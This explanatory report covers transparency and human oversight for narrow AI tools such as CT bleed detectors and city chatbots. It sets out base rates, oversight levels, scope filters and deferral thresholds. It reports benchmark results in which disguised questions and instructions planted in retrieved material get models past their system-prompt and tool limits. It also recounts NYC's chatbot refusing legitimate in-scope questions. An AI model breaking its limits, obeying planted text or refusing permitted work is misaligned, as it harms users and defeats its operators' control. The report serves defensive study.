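# Transparency and oversight controls for single-domain AI tools

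## What is a single-domain AI tool, and what does overseeing it involve?

A single-domain AI tool is an AI product that a company or public body offers for one defined job in one field. Hospitals use such tools to flag bleeding on head scans, employers use them to rank job applicants, and lenders use them to score loans. Some cities run chatbots that answer questions about local rules. All of these tools make mistakes, and a person looking at a single result often cannot tell whether it is wrong. Two kinds of control address this problem. Transparency means giving a particular audience the information it needs to use, check or contest the tool. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor the tool and intervene to reduce the harm it may do.

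The definition concerns the product and leaves open what kind of model runs inside it.

### Narrow products and narrow models

Some tools run a task-specific model, which produces one kind of output. Developers train it to reproduce known answers, such as radiologists' labels for whether a scan shows a bleed. Other tools are narrow products built on a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between the two kinds of model mainly to training. Developers train a general-purpose language model to fill in hidden words in large amounts of text. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for many tasks it wasn't trained to do.

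A company can take a general-purpose model, instruct it to answer only questions about one city's rules, connect it to the city's documents and sell the result as a permit assistant. The product is now narrow, but the model can still draft a contract or write a poem, and only the instructions and filters around it prevent this. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of one job, makes a limited difference because it modifies a model that already works. Wang and colleagues still count a general-purpose model as general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it for a prediction task.

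Both the bleeding detector and the permit assistant can therefore give wrong answers to the questions they were built for, but the permit assistant can also answer questions it was never meant to take. A narrow model can still be misused, since a detector trained on adults will return a result for a child unless something blocks the scan. To test a task-specific model, evaluators set aside labelled cases from the same task and count the errors, and Wang and colleagues note that other evaluators can repeat the test. Wrapping a general-purpose model in a product with a defined job also gives evaluators a specific job to test, but it does not limit what users can type or what the model can write back.

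The line is not perfectly clear. Wang and colleagues mention BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in blanks but does not generate fluent new text. For a product team, what a model can output is probably more useful to know than its label. A buyer cannot infer this from the tool's field either. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) write that most medical imaging systems use specialised models, but they also list medical imaging among the functions that generative tools are rapidly absorbing.

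### A tool that flags bleeding on head scans

Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and hospitals look for it with computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to image the head in slices. In a busy department, scans wait in a queue for a radiologist. A flagging tool analyses each scan as it arrives and alerts the radiologist to suspicious ones, so that the radiologist can read those first.

The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared one such tool, Scaida BrainCT-ICH. A tool's intended use is the provider's statement of what it is for, who may use it, on whom and under which conditions. Trained radiologists may use this one to help prioritise head CT scans, taken without contrast dye, of patients aged 22 or over. It analyses the set of images and sends a single finding, bleeding suspected or not, to the hospital's worklist software. It has no screen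 of its own and does not identify which of five types of bleeding it may have found. It removes no scan from the queue. Radiologists read unflagged scans as they would without the tool, and they must view the full images of flagged ones. FDA's *Product Classification* limits the whole device category to triage and notification and excludes any other information from the image analysis.

Two tools can share a scanner, a patient and a type of algorithm and still need different tests and warnings because their intended uses differ. In June 2026 the agency cleared a second product, Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which processes the same type of scan as the flagging tool. According to FDA (2026), it outlines unusually dense areas inside the skull and measures their volume. An error for this tool is a volume that is off by some millilitres, whereas an error for the flagging tool is a wrong yes or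 no. The provider's test goal for Hyperdensity was an average error below 7.5 millilitres.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A flagging tool can miss a bleed, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a scan without one. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it does not flag. When an alert appears, a radiologist most wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of all scans that show a bleed.

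The invented counts below are for one tool, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, used in two parts of a hospital.

| | Emergency department | Inpatient wards |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scans with a bleed (base rate) | 60 (6%) | 300 (30%) |
| Bleeds flagged | 54 | 270 |
| Bleeds missed | 6 | 30 |
| False alarms | 47 | 35 |
| Bleed-free scans left unflagged | 893 | 665 |
| Share of flags that are right | 53% | 89% |
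| Share of unflagged scans with a bleed | 0.7% | 4.3% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but nearly half its alerts are wrong in the emergency department, compared with about one in nine on the wards. The absence of a flag is reassuring in the emergency department but much less so on the wards, where about one unflagged scan in 23 has a bleed.

Real hospitals show the same pattern. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, a 2022 evaluation of the commercial tool Aidoc at one trauma centre, found bleeding on 6.3% of emergency scans and 30.3% of inpatient scans. In the emergency group, 46 of the tool's 71 flags were right, or 65% (the paper prints 68.8%, which does not match its own counts). Among inpatients, 127 of 136 were right, or 93%. The tool also caught a larger share of the bleeds among inpatients, 90% against 82%,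 so its sensitivity cannot be assumed to stay the same across patient groups. Base rates can also differ widely within one emergency population. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage*, from 2025, reports bleeds in 38.4% of patients with major trauma and 9.6% of those with minor trauma.

How common a condition is among the test scans affects how a buyer should read a test report. The provider of Scaida BrainCT-ICH tested it on 294 scans, of which 63.9% showed bleeding, and the FDA summary gives a sensitivity of 0.867 and a specificity of 0.887. With that share of bleeds, about 93% of the tool's flags would be correct. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a department where 6% of scans show a bleed, only about a third of its flags would be correct.

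Other tools have performed better in published studies. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026) pooled the published studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* and found that FDA-approved tools had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 95.8%, close to the figures for the invented tool above. They interpreted their results as showing that the algorithms performed about as well as experienced clinicians. A second review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage*, also found high accuracy but rated the certainty of the evidence as low, largely because of how the studies selected their patients.

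Providers generally have to trade missed bleeds against false alarms. A detector typically computes a score and raises a flag above some cut-off, so lowering the cut-off catches more bleeds but produces more false alarms. Competing products can show the same trade-off. When *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (2025) compared three AI services in routine work, the most sensitive was also significantly less specific than the other two. The right balance depends on how much harm each error causes. A missed bleed leaves the patient waiting in the ordinary queue, perhaps with false reassurance. A false alarm moves a patient without a bleed ahead of others, and frequent false alarms lead radiologists to ignore the alerts.

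### Who needs to know what, and who can act

Four parties have a stake in those numbers, and each of them holds different powers.

The provider builds the tool and puts it on the market. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces a similar definition from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, under which a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider specifies the intended use, sets the cut-off, holds the test results and can retrain or withdraw the model. To do this well, it needs hospitals to report errors. A provider that builds on someone else's general-purpose model is in a weaker position because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its makers built it.

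The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work, here the hospital. It decides which scanners feed the tool and who receives the alerts, and it can switch the tool off, but it usually cannot alter the model. It needs performance figures for patients and machines like its own, with the base rate stated.

A reviewer checks individual outputs and can accept, change or reject them. For the CT tool, this is the radiologist. She can override a flag in seconds but cannot change the cut-off. A pooled sensitivity is of little use to her when she is checking a scan. It is more useful to know which scans the tool tends to get wrong, such as those blurred by movement or taken after surgery.

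The affected person is the one the tool helps to make a decision about, in this case the patient. The patient never sees the worklist and may not know that software reordered it. Wang and colleagues list notice and explanation among the expectations that US policymakers formed for automated decisions before general-purpose models arrived. A patient who has neither can hardly ask for a second look or make a specific complaint. Transparency therefore always has to be defined for a particular audience, because a technical report that satisfies the hospital's physicist is of no use to the patient.

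### What counts as oversight

"Human oversight" can mean anything from a radiologist's glance to a government audit. The most developed recent definition came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

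Under this definition, a radiologist who notices an odd pattern of alerts is not overseeing the tool unless the hospital has given her that task, along with the time and training for it. A safety officer who can see the error rate but cannot get the tool suspended is not overseeing it either, because the officer can monitor but not intervene. A signature on every report does not by itself prove oversight, because signatures are not part of the definition. The definition leaves open how much mitigation is "sufficient", and perhaps it has to.

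Gaube and colleagues separate two layers. The task layer includes the task itself, such as finding a bleed on a scan, along with the tool, the radiologists and emergency doctors who act on its flags, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer around it includes the people who watch that work for risks, their software, and the time and authority they have. One person may have a role in both layers. A radiologist who reads a flagged scan is using the tool, and when she rejects and reports the flag, she is overseeing it.

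The oversight layer then divides into at least three levels.

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. The radiologist compares the flag with the images, earlier scans and the patient's history, and she can override it, change the reading order or ask for a second opinion. The tool that Gaube and colleagues describe may also display scores and highlighted regions. With a tool like Scaida BrainCT-ICH she has only the flag and the scan. She can check a false alarm at once, but a miss stays invisible until she reaches that scan in the ordinary queue.
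- **Systemic oversight** deals with many cases over time. Senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, say every week or month. They look for drift, a change in data, users or setting after release that alters the tool's performance. They can have the model recalibrated or retrained, narrow its use or suspend it. Base rates complicate their work, since a jump in alerts may mean that the tool has changed or only that sicker patients have arrived.
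- **Compliance oversight** deals with legal and contractual duties. Compliance officers and regulators compare actual use with approved use, through audits and reports of serious incidents, and can restrict the tool or withdraw its approval. If a hospital had begun to run the tool on teenagers, this level should find out. Gaube and colleagues describe this monitoring as real-time in their main text, but their CT example relies on periodic audits and on reviews that an incident sets off, which seems more realistic.

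The levels depend on one another. The radiologist cannot retune the model, so she has to report what she sees to people who can, and they need such reports to spot patterns. Responsibility can also get lost between overseers. Gaube and colleagues found this risk in a hiring tool with only two designated people. They applied the framework to four fields in all and included a template for documenting the arrangements, which is reasonable evidence that organisations can use it. Worked examples cannot show whether hospitals that organise oversight this way harm fewer patients.

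### Preventing, revealing and limiting errors

Controls can also be grouped by how they address errors. *Article 3* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Some controls lower the probability by preventing errors, such as a check that rejects scans of patients under 22. Others limit the harm once an error has happened. Because the CT tool never removes a scan from the queue, a miss should delay the patient's diagnosis, whereas removing the scan might have prevented it. A third group reveals errors, for example through a log of overrides or a monthly comparison of flags with final reports. These controls reduce harm only if somebody with the power to act learns of the error soon enough.

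One control may serve two of these purposes. When radiologists read unflagged scans as usual, they find the tool's misses and limit the harm those misses cause. This works only while they read the scans as carefully as they did before they had the tool, and a long run of correct results gives them reason to read less carefully.

This raises practical questions about how to keep a tool to its job, when it should leave a case to a person, what to tell and show each audience, and whether reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. Other questions are how to find failures after release, how a product team can choose and test its controls, how those controls differ from the governance of general-purpose models, and how far the evidence supports any of them.

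## How can a tool be kept to the job it was built for?

A scope control is a technical or contractual limit that keeps a tool to its intended use. Several can apply to one request, starting with rules on who may use the tool and ending with limits on what it can do in other systems. They all check whether a request belongs to the tool's job, but not whether the answer is right. An airline's chatbot and one run by New York City gave costly or unlawful advice on the subjects they were meant to cover.

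### The intended-use statement and the login

The statement of intended use comes first because every later control enforces some part of it. A regulator can cite the bleeding detector's age limit against a provider that markets the tool for teenagers, and a hospital can use the statement to see which patients fall outside the approved use. The statement alone blocks nothing, so a hospital that connects its scanner to the tool will also send it a 15-year-old's images.

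A useful statement also names what falls outside the job. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of a language model that answers questions about configuring a clinical research platform. A user might ask it which treatment to choose. The paper treats answering as a risk, even if the answer is technically correct, because it could breach regulations or professional norms. The provider therefore has to list treatment advice as outside the tool's job and test whether the tool declines to give it.

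The deployer can limit access to people who have completed training, usually by tying the login to a staff role. This keeps a receptionist from reading an alert as a diagnosis, but it doesn't stop a trained radiologist from starting to treat unflagged scans as clear on a busy night. Public tools rarely restrict access this way. New York's MyCity chatbot made visitors accept its limitations before they could type, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), but clicking to accept shows very little about what a visitor has understood.

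### Conditions that software can check

Engineers who build automated driving systems have a well-developed way to turn a statement of intended use into limits a machine can enforce. They define an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and outside heavy snow.

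A geofence, a boundary stored on a digital map, enforces the location limit. The booking app refuses trips that start or end outside the boundary, the route planner leaves out roads beyond it, and the car continually checks its position against it. A geofence cannot detect fog or a flooded street inside the boundary, so the system needs sensors and weather data. It also needs a plan for conditions that change during a trip, such as stopping safely or handing control to a driver, whose attention it must then monitor. Staying within these limits does not ensure that the car drives well.

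Input checks can keep a medical imaging tool to the kinds of scans it was built for. An image file usually has a header with details such as the patient's age, the type of scan and the scanner model. Before analysing the images, the tool can compare these entries with the permitted values and reject, for example, an MRI scan, a child's scan or a file from an unsupported machine. The check depends on the header being complete and accurate. If a technician leaves the contrast field blank, the header won't show whether the patient received dye, so the provider has to decide in advance whether to reject scans with a blank field. Rejecting them keeps the tool within its scope but excludes some patients it could have served.

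The worklist should mark a rejected scan as "not analysed". Otherwise, a radiologist who sees no flag may assume that the tool analysed the scan and found nothing.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A scan can pass every header check and still differ from anything in the model's training data, perhaps because a metal implant has streaked the image. Out-of-distribution detection looks for such scans. An image model converts each scan into a list of numbers, and similar scans get similar lists. The detector measures how far a new scan's list is from the training scans' lists and rejects the scan if the distance exceeds a cut-off.

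The distance check can catch a knee scan with a header that says "head". It is much weaker on inputs that look ordinary but differ in a medically important way. A 15-year-old's head scan may be very similar to adult scans, so the distance check cannot replace the age check. The model's confidence cannot replace either check, because models can be confident about inputs unlike any in their training data.

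Tools that answer questions can use a text version of this check. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes one for railway engineers. The tool searches its documents for relevant passages, converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers, and computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the average is below 0.3, the tool rejects the question. A second check, with a threshold of 0.5, runs after the model writes its answer. A low score at the first check can mean that the question is not about railways or that the search returned poor passages for a valid question, so the tool can reject questions it should answer.

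### Telling a language model to stay on topic

Topics don't have sharp boundaries. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), an early project to train chatbots to stay on topic, gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. After receiving a flight number, the user asks how to get a pilot's licence. The question is about flying but not about booking a flight, so a filter that looked for aviation words would let it through.

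The easiest control is to write the limits into the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's messages. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such limits hold, using system prompts written for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave rules for resisting manipulation and supplied a standard refusal.

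The researchers then gave each assistant 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. For a harder test, a language model rewrote each off-topic question to look like a request the assistant should accept while still asking for the same information. For example, a banking assistant might receive an astronomy question inside a message about an account. These are some of the English results.

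| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

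The first three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lei and colleagues tested 20 such models and combined acceptance and refusal into one score, which is zero for a model that refuses everything. Mistral scored highest of the 20, at about 80 out of 100, although it refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored about 97, so by 2025 the best commercial models could largely keep to their instructions in this test. Cheaper models from the same companies did much worse, and a company that wants an inexpensive chatbot may well choose one of them.

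The test uses exam questions, which are easy to recognise as off-topic for a bank, and requests that someone deliberately disguised. It leaves out a common kind of request that falls between these, such as the traveller's question about a pilot's licence.

Models also refused less often after accepting an off-topic question, which a product team would miss if it tested only single questions. In a test with an HR assistant, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at first, but only 53.0% after it had accepted one disguised question. Gemma-3 and Mistral barely changed on plain questions but became far more likely to accept disguised ones.

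Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each user message that told the model to refer back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 93.8% of disguised questions, up from 37.3%, but accepted only 56.6% of legitimate ones, down from 96.7%. A fix that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on any other model, with legitimate questions included.

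Newer results support the same conclusion. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions. When the system prompt set a limit and the user asked for something that would break it, models kept to the limit 84.6% of the time on average. That figure covers language, format and disclosure rules as well as topics, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results. Overall scores, which also cover conflicting instructions hidden in material the model retrieves, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but the differences between models are large enough that it is worth a buyer asking which model a product runs.

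### Separate topic filters

A provider can also put a separate filter in front of the main model. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a simple version for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. A small language-model call labels each message as on-topic or off-topic before the tool searches any documents. The filter lets greetings through and declines sales pitches, job applications and spam, which are easy to tell from questions about protein structures.

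Harder cases need a filter trained on examples, which a new product doesn't yet have. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) tried to solve this by using GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user questions. The question was off-topic in half the pairs. They trained small models on part of this data to judge whether a question fitted its system prompt.

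On 17,201 held-out pairs, the best filter caught 99% of off-topic questions, and 99% of the questions it blocked were off-topic. GPT-4o, when instructed to refuse off-topic questions, caught 97%, and 94% of the questions it refused were off-topic. A simple cosine-similarity threshold caught only 42%.

These figures come from a test set in which half the questions were off-topic. Real users mostly ask on-topic questions, and that changes the result just as base rates change the value of a bleeding alert. Suppose a tool receives 10,000 questions a day, 5% of them off-topic, and its filter catches 90% of the off-topic questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest.

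| | Off-topic questions | Legitimate questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Let through | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |

The filter lets 50 off-topic questions through and turns away 190 people with legitimate ones, about 30% of everyone it blocks. This may be too strict for a permit assistant, because a shop owner who gets no answer may miss a deadline, while an unwanted poem does the city almost no harm. The same strictness could be justified for a tool that users might ask for medical advice.

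If the error rates from GovTech's balanced test carried over to the same 5% rate, the best filter would wrongly block about 95 legitimate questions a day and the instructed GPT-4o about 590, although the two seemed close in the test itself. Those 590 would be more than half of GPT-4o's refusals.

These rates probably would not carry over to other data, since a language model wrote both the training and the test questions. Chua and colleagues also ran their filters on three outside collections of harmful requests, which count as off-topic for a specialised tool. The filter that had caught 99% on the artificial data caught between 74% and 83% of these requests, and their other trained filter caught between 86% and 99%.

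In a more recent paper, *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter for a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They took 250 harmless questions from its users, had language models generate 250 off-topic ones, and trained a small model on both. To improve each new batch of artificial questions, they used explanations from another language model, which was set the task of telling artificial and real questions apart. The test set held 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic questions, all real and labelled by people.

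The results were far worse than GovTech's. The main measure was macro F1, which gives the on-topic and off-topic groups equal weight, so a filter that does badly on the rarer one can't score well. The trained filter scored 0.66, and GPT-5.2, prompted to do the same job, scored 0.45. The trained filter was right on 76% of questions, but a filter that blocked nothing would have been right on 77%, because 77% of the test questions were on-topic. Without the extra training, the same small model scored 0.44 and was right on 77%, the same as blocking nothing.

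These numbers are rough because they rest on only 46 off-topic questions. Another language model also wrote the prompt for GPT-5.2, so a careful engineer might have got better results from it. The drop from artificial to real questions is still the most useful finding for a product team, because it means a filter that scores 99% before launch needs a second test on what users actually type.

### Instructions or a filter?

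Chua and colleagues compared a trained filter directly with an instructed model. The filter did better, but the model was from 2024 and the questions were artificial. Lakara and colleagues compared a trained filter with a prompted one. Neither study tested a trained filter against a current flagship model with good instructions and real users, so the evidence for filters is weaker than it looks from the headline scores.

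Instructions to stay on topic cost almost nothing to add, and the model processes them together with the whole conversation. It can therefore interpret a follow-up such as "and for a five-year-old?", which a filter that sees one message at a time cannot. But the user's text goes into the same model and can override the instructions. A small filter adds little delay, about 0.03 seconds per question in GovTech's test, and the team can adjust its cut-off or retrain it without changing the main model.

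Many products could use both, but they would wrongly block more questions. Suppose the main model in the table above also refuses nine in ten of the 50 off-topic questions that get past the filter, and 1% of the legitimate ones. Five off-topic questions then get an answer, but the number of wrongly refused users rises from 190 to 283. More than five may get an answer in practice, since a disguise that gets a question past the filter might also get it past the model.

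A more helpful refusal can reduce the harm of rejecting valid questions. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university assistant for academic policy whose strict filters rejected valid questions because they contained a forbidden term. Now, when the assistant rejects a question, it searches the permitted content for related material and suggests another way to ask. The developers have left it to future studies to test whether students use these suggestions, though the approach sounds sensible.

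### Approved documents and output checks

Many narrow chatbots search an approved set of documents and pass the matching passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. A permit assistant built this way is less likely to use another city's rules. Its answers can still be wrong, because the search can return the wrong passage, the document can be out of date, and the model can misinterpret a correct passage or fill a gap from its training. The protein database's help desk instructs its model to state when the passages are not enough to answer a question, but this is another system-prompt instruction and has the same weaknesses as the others.

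Output checks examine a draft answer before the user sees it. In the university assistant, a second step corrects minor policy violations and rejects drafts with major ones. The tool also requires citations in substantive answers. A citation lets a student look up the source, but a model can cite a real document that does not support its claim. The check has to compare the answer with the cited passage to catch this error.

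An output check can also miss out-of-scope answers if it measures the wrong qualities. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) tested a tool for designing drug molecules on ten requests outside its scope, such as one for a metal-organic framework, a porous crystalline material. The tool seldom recognised that the requests were out of scope. The language model that judged the answers rated them as clear and relevant, so a check for clarity and relevance would have passed them. The team had to score adherence to scope separately to see the problem.

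### Permissions in other systems

Some tools can also act, for example by sending a message or changing a record. The safest way to limit these actions is outside the model, through the permissions of the account the tool uses. If a city gives its permit assistant an account that can read records but not change them, the permit system will reject the assistant's command to approve a permit, no matter what the model writes.

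McCauley and colleagues' results support this approach. Models broke system-prompt limits on which tools they could call more often than any other kind of limit, including limits on topic. They also did worse when the conflicting instruction came from retrieved material, such as an email or a web page, sticking to the user's original request only 69.6% of the time on average.

AI tools can cause harm by misunderstanding a task, as well as through attacks. *SABER* (2026) tested AI agents that write and run code in realistic project folders. It attributes 47.7% of harmful runs to a misunderstood task and 25.4% to instructions planted in the material. Most tasks that an agent misunderstands are presumably on-topic, so a topic filter would let them through. An account with narrow permissions limits the damage from either cause, but it cannot prevent mistakes within the permitted actions. For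 example, a tool allowed to update permit records can still update the wrong one.

### Wrong answers on the right topic

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the reply. It offered the reduced rate even to people who had already travelled, if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to an Air Canada web page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within days, but the airline would not pay the refund.

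Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

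The question was clearly on-topic for an airline, so every topic filter should have allowed it, but comparing the reply with the linked page could have exposed the error. Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. The case also does not settle whether a disclaimer would have helped, because the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced.

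New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. At a panel, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government" (The Markup, 2024). *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (The Markup, March 2024) had reported that the bot's answers allowed employers to take workers' tips and landlords to reject tenants because of their source of income. In tests by The Markup and the newsroom THE CITY, its answers also allowed shops to refuse cash, which a city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage. A business owner might reasonably ask any of these questions.

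Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that the city left the bot online. A spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that people should use it only for business-related content and double-check its answers against the links provided. The city also corrected some answers and, according to The Markup, appeared to narrow the range of questions the bot would take. A narrower range could help only by keeping the bot away from subjects it got wrong, which included the rules it was meant to explain.

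In March 2025 the city widened the bot's scope to general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the bot also refused questions within that scope. Asked about trash collection, business licences or cash assistance, it sometimes replied, "My knowledge is currently limited to New York City government topics." The technology office had reviewed 48 questions that the bot should have answered and found 23 unanswered, though those 48 may not be typical of all questions. The refusals could be arbitrary. In the auditors' own tests, the bot declined a question about business trash, then answered it when they repeated it. It also failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but succeeded after the auditors reordered the words. They expected this problem to affect people with learning disabilities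 or limited English the most.

The city and its auditors never agreed on how often the bot was right. The office claimed more than 95% accuracy every week. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of recorded prompts instead of the number of questions asked, and they calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 gave it a thumbs-down, though people who get a bad answer may be more likely to leave a rating.

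In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and the chatbot's page directed visitors to the city's main website. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirmed the removal in July and reported that city agencies were still using other AI tools.

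## When should the tool leave a case to a person?

New York's chatbot gave wrong answers on the subjects the city had built it for, and limiting a tool's topics cannot prevent such errors. Deferral, in which the tool passes a case to a person instead of deciding it, can prevent some of them. It helps only if the tool can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and the person does better on those cases.

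### Answering only above a threshold

The simplest form of deferral is selective prediction. The tool computes a confidence score for each case, answers the cases that score above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. The share of cases it answers is its coverage. The invented counts below show how raising the threshold affects a tool that receives 1,000 cases.

| Confidence needed to answer | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases for people |
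|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 115 | 11.5% | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 55 | 6.9% | 200 |
| 90% | 600 | 25 | 4.2% | 400 |
| 95% | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 600 |

At the strictest setting the tool makes 10 errors instead of 115, but staff have to review 600 cases.

The counts assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that each score matches how often the tool is right. For example, a calibrated tool is right on 90% of the cases it scores at 90%. Without calibration, a hospital can't infer the error rate from the threshold. Suppose the tool is right on only 85% of the cases it scores at 97%. A hospital that sets the threshold at 95%, expecting at most one error in 20, will get about three in 20 on those cases. The provider can correct this by running the tool on labelled cases and replacing each raw score with the accuracy measured at that score.

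As well as being calibrated, the tool's score has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A tool that is right 88.5% of the time and gives every case a score of 88.5% is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which cases to pass to a person. Recalibration normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't fix a score that ranks cases badly.

### When a review is worth its cost

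The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let *c* be the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. For a given case, let *p* be the probability that the tool is wrong and *h* the probability that the reviewer is wrong. If the tool decides, the expected cost is *pc*. If the reviewer decides, it is *r* + *hc*, because the organisation pays for the review and the reviewer may still make a mistake. Deferring is cheaper when *pc* is greater than *r* + *hc*. Dividing by *c* gives the rule:

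defer when *p* > *r*/*c* + *h*

If an error costs 200, a review costs 5 and the reviewer errs 1% of the time, the tool should leave a case to a person when its chance of error exceeds 5/200 + 1% = 3.5%. A tool with calibrated scores should answer only when its confidence is at least 96.5%. If an error costs only 20, the threshold rises to 26%, and the tool should decide most cases itself.

One tool may need both thresholds. If a missed bleed counts as a loss of 200 and a false alarm as a loss of 20, the tool should refer a "no bleed" answer to a person at a 4% chance of error, but it can issue a far less certain alert on its own.

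The reviewer's error rate is the easiest part of the rule to get wrong, because *h* may differ between easy and hard cases. A radiologist might err on 1% of scans overall but on 10% of those blurred by movement. For a blurred scan, the threshold for deferring is then 12.5%. If the tool has an 8% chance of error on that scan, the expected cost is 16 if the tool decides and 25 if the radiologist reviews it. A team that used her overall error rate would calculate the expected cost of review as 7 and send her the scan. Teams therefore need to measure *h* on the kinds of cases the tool would defer.

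### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data and does not need calibrated scores. It produces a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set includes the right one. For a bleeding detector and a guarantee of 90%, it works like this:

1. The provider collects scans with known answers that it did not use to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. For each scan, it subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. If a scan shows a bleed and the model gave bleeding a probability of 0.8, the result is 0.2. Larger results mean worse predictions.
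3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. With *n* scans, the position is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Suppose the 90th result is 0.7.
4. For a new scan, the tool keeps every answer that would give a result of 0.7 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model assigns a probability of 0.85 to bleeding and 0.15 to no bleeding, only "bleeding" stays in the set, and the tool reports it. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, both answers stay and the tool defers to a person.

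The guarantee holds because, if the new scan comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The result therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the cut-off, in which case the set contains the right answer. This is true even for a poor model, which leaves both answers in the set more often. The guarantee fails if new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases, for instance after the hospital buys a different scanner, and the procedure gives no warning when this happens.

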